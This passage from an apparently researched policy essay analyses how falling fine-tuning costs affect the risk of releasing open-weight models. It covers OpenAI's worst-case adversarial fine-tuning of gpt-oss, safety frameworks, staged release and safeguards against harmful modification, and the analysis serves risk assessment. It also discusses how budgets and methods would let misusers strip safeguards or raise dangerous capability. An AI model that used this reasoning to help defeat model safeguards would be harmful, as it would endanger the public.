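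The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, it scored slightly better than o3 on one internal test and about the same on average in tests run with an outside organisation. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

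The extra training helped much less in computer security than in biology. Most of the remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and training on security problems did little to fix them. A gain like this has no price yet, so the waiting-time formula can't be used for it.

The test may have missed some of what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as small and incomplete and their tools as basic, and they note that differences of a few points could be noise. They also compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models without the same fine-tuning, which understates what those models could do and probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

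In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its model against whatever else was available at the time, which they call a moving target, and made the release decision without external oversight. Outside groups ran some of the tests and commented on the work, but OpenAI alone decided what result would be good enough. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues partly accept the objection about a moving target. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases in risk can add up across releases.

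### What a test at release says about later years

The waiting-time formula also works in reverse. If a developer spends B on fine-tuning its own model before release, the same training will cost

B ÷ fᵗ

after t years. The test therefore gives a rough preview of what someone with that much smaller budget could do later. The table assumes a $1 million test in December 2026.

| Scenario | Equivalent budget in December 2029 | Equivalent budget in December 2031 |
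|---|---|---|
| Slow | $296,000 | $132,000 |
| Middle | $51,000 | $7,000 |
| Fast | $11,000 | $560 |

In the middle scenario, a test with a seven-figure budget covers the lone professional for at least 4.6 years. It covers RAND's organised group, which already has $1 million, only on the day of the test. Covering the lone professional for five years would cost the developer $1.4 million. Covering the group for that long would cost about $143 million, which is more than GPT-4 cost to train.

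A developer with a large test budget can therefore estimate in practice what individuals will be able to do years after release, but not what well-funded groups will be able to do. For those groups, it has to judge whether better methods are likely to appear, because it can't test with methods that may take another five years to develop.

Even for individuals, spending 143 times as much on 2026 methods does not fully substitute for having the methods of 2031, because a longer run with the old methods may level off at a lower score. In 2025, OpenAI could use o3 and an early version of it to help make training examples. By 2031, someone with $7,000 may have a free teacher model that is far better than either. Better search tools and software for running agents would also help the later buyer, with no further training.

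A user's time and money also limit how many attempts they can make, so Zhang asks whether a test should count success in 5 attempts or in 100. Allowing 100 attempts costs 20 times as much. For a fixed model, the cost of an attempt falls mainly with the price of computing, by a factor of 1.35 a year in the middle scenario, so it would take about ten years for 100 attempts to cost what 5 cost at release. A test that already allows many attempts will therefore not go out of date quickly as attempts get cheaper.

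Some of the errors make the test overestimate the danger. A developer's engineers know the model better than any outsider and may have methods that nobody else will have for years, so they can probably do more with $1 million. But a low score is still weaker evidence than a high one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

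A developer can reduce the guesswork by repeating the test on the released weights every year or two with the newest teachers and methods. This would give other people time to prepare, improve the estimate for the next release, and provide the measurements that forecasts of fine-tuning costs now lack.

### When money is not the obstacle

Falling costs would matter little if money were rarely the barrier. In 2023, Chan et al. and Seger et al. listed skill and suitable data as barriers separate from money, and the gpt-oss study supports them. Its team noted that a novice would probably have lacked the expertise to assemble some of the training data. Even with that data, the fine-tuned model still performed worse than human experts on some practical laboratory questions.

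Many uses of a better model also require work outside the computer. Suppose a team wants to use the $1 million improvement to develop a new battery material, and the laboratory work costs another $500,000. After five years of the middle scenario, the improvement costs about $7,000, but the whole project still costs about $507,000, roughly a third of its original $1.5 million. A person with $10,000 could then pay for the improvement but not the project. Cheaper computing also does little to change the organisation and physical infrastructure of possible misusers, two other attributes in Zhang's description of them.

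The objection is much weaker for work done entirely on a computer, where there may be no laboratory to pay for. *Small models, big threats* (2026) profiles how open models have become more capable and more efficient, and how this has changed the amount of computing one person would need for several kinds of harmful campaign. These amounts overlap heavily with those for ordinary academic and commercial projects, so a cloud company couldn't recognise such a campaign by its computing use alone.

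Skill is also a less stable barrier than it looks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes security exercises that people had generally struggled to solve, even with AI assistance. Newer agents later solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The waiting times are therefore best read as the earliest dates at which money stops being the obstacle. Physical projects may become feasible much later, or never. For digital projects, the formula's dates could be roughly right, provided the data exists and agents can do most of the work.

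### What safety frameworks say about later changes

The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, deals with future modification more directly than most. Developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model behind a paid service. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

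- green, where the remaining risk is acceptable even for modified versions, and the developer can publish the weights
- yellow, where the developer should limit access or release the model in stages
- red, where the developer should suspend the release

Tse and colleagues leave the size of the extra safety margin to judgement. They ask developers to test again after a significant change, for example in the training data, architecture or release method. These are mostly changes that the developer makes, so a cheaper chip or a new teacher model from another company wouldn't obviously trigger a new test. However, the framework recommends periodically reviewing how capabilities are adding up across releases.

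Companies' policies are less specific about who might modify a model. Zhang collected the descriptions of possible misusers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026, and only one gives a sum of money. Magic, a company that builds coding models, imagined a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. That person has the skill of a beginner and the budget of RAND's ten-person group, which shows how loosely skill and budget can be connected. Other policies use terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe a possible misuser at all.

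Several policies say that tests should reflect realistic resources. Microsoft wants testing effort extrapolated to what real actors could afford, and Meta wants to consider money and access to computing. Without a stated budget and date, an outsider can't check whether a developer has done either. Zhang adds that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major open-weight developers have mostly not published such descriptions, even though they can't correct a mistake after release.

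Official guidance has focused on the period before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 acknowledges that developers will find it hard to monitor an open-weight model after release, and encourages them to add safeguards beforehand, document the model and tell later users about its risks. At that time, neither the United States nor Britain had binding rules specific to open-weight models, and China's rules for AI services dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also cites draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that covers misuse over a model's whole life and recommends considering the risk a release adds.

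A developer could fill much of this gap with one sentence that names a budget, a skill level and a number of years, such as "a lone professional with $10,000, within five years." That description is specific enough to turn into a test budget, unlike "a well-resourced actor."

### Stricter tests before release

People who agree that fine-tuning gets cheaper disagree about what developers and governments should do. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, takes one of the strictest positions in *The Closing Window*. He argues that governments should keep the option of restraining AI development. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released, and considers releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse. He wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

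Barnett cites estimates of software progress that range from 3x to 60x a year. At those rates, a $1 million cost would fall to $1,000 in 1.7 to 6.3 years, even if chips got no cheaper. However, those rates are for new models, not for a model that has already been released.

Uncertainty this large favours caution when a mistake can't be undone, but "could be modified" has no clear limit. An agency with $1 billion could train a dangerous model from scratch, so it could presumably turn almost any capable open-weight model into one. A workable rule has to specify a budget and a period, and account for what legitimate users lose when a developer withholds a model.

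Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also note that the main weakness of any voluntary test is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release is less drastic. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. More users then got access through a paid service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

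The waiting times suggest that a short delay mainly affects the rich. If the developer in the $1 million example holds back the weights until December 2027, a group with $1 million loses a year. A small company would have had to wait until spring 2029 anyway, and a lone professional until mid-2031, so neither date changes. (This assumes that chips and methods improve just as fast without the release. Some methods come from people who experiment on the model itself, so the later dates might slip a little.)

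The best-funded actors are also the most likely to have alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between closed and open models, the time a sophisticated group needs to find a substitute, and the time defenders need to find one. The available evidence measures only the first. Anyone who argues that restriction causes a useful delay should therefore specify whom it delays and what other options they have. A staged release may do more good by giving defenders early access than by delaying anyone else.

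Making the model itself harder to misuse, by contrast, helps most against small budgets. In the middle scenario, a safeguard that makes a harmful change ten times as expensive adds 2.3 years to the wait for everyone who cannot immediately afford the higher price. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the initial training data the most promising approach, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned, but they warn that a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. OpenAI used a milder version of this filtering for gpt-oss, roughly halving some of the biology-related text. This had little visible effect, and the model's biology scores were still in line with its general ability. If one well-funded group overcomes a safeguard and publishes the result, the extra wait ends for everyone.

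### Using the delay to build defences

The time before an ability becomes cheap is useful if people prepare during it. Bengio and colleagues group possible measures by whether they prevent a shock, keep essential services running during it, help people recover or reduce vulnerability to the next one. Examples are screening orders for synthetic DNA, isolating infected parts of a computer network and keeping backups offline. Such measures also help against dangerous models from other developers, which no single company's release policy can do. Wallace and colleagues also call for broader investment in resilience, because they expect even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level.

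There is little evidence that these measures work against AI-related harm, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and funding has been modest. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but resilience is one of several causes that money is meant to cover. Defensive tools can also help attackers, for instance if they obtain a program that finds software flaws.

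The schedule is the harder problem. In the middle scenario, a lone professional can afford the fine-tuning after 4.6 years, so a defence that takes four years to build would be ready in time. In the fast scenario it would be almost a year late, and later still if a richer group shares its fine-tuned version. Planners should therefore work to the fast scenario, even though it is not the most likely one, because finishing a useful defence too early does much less harm than finishing it too late.
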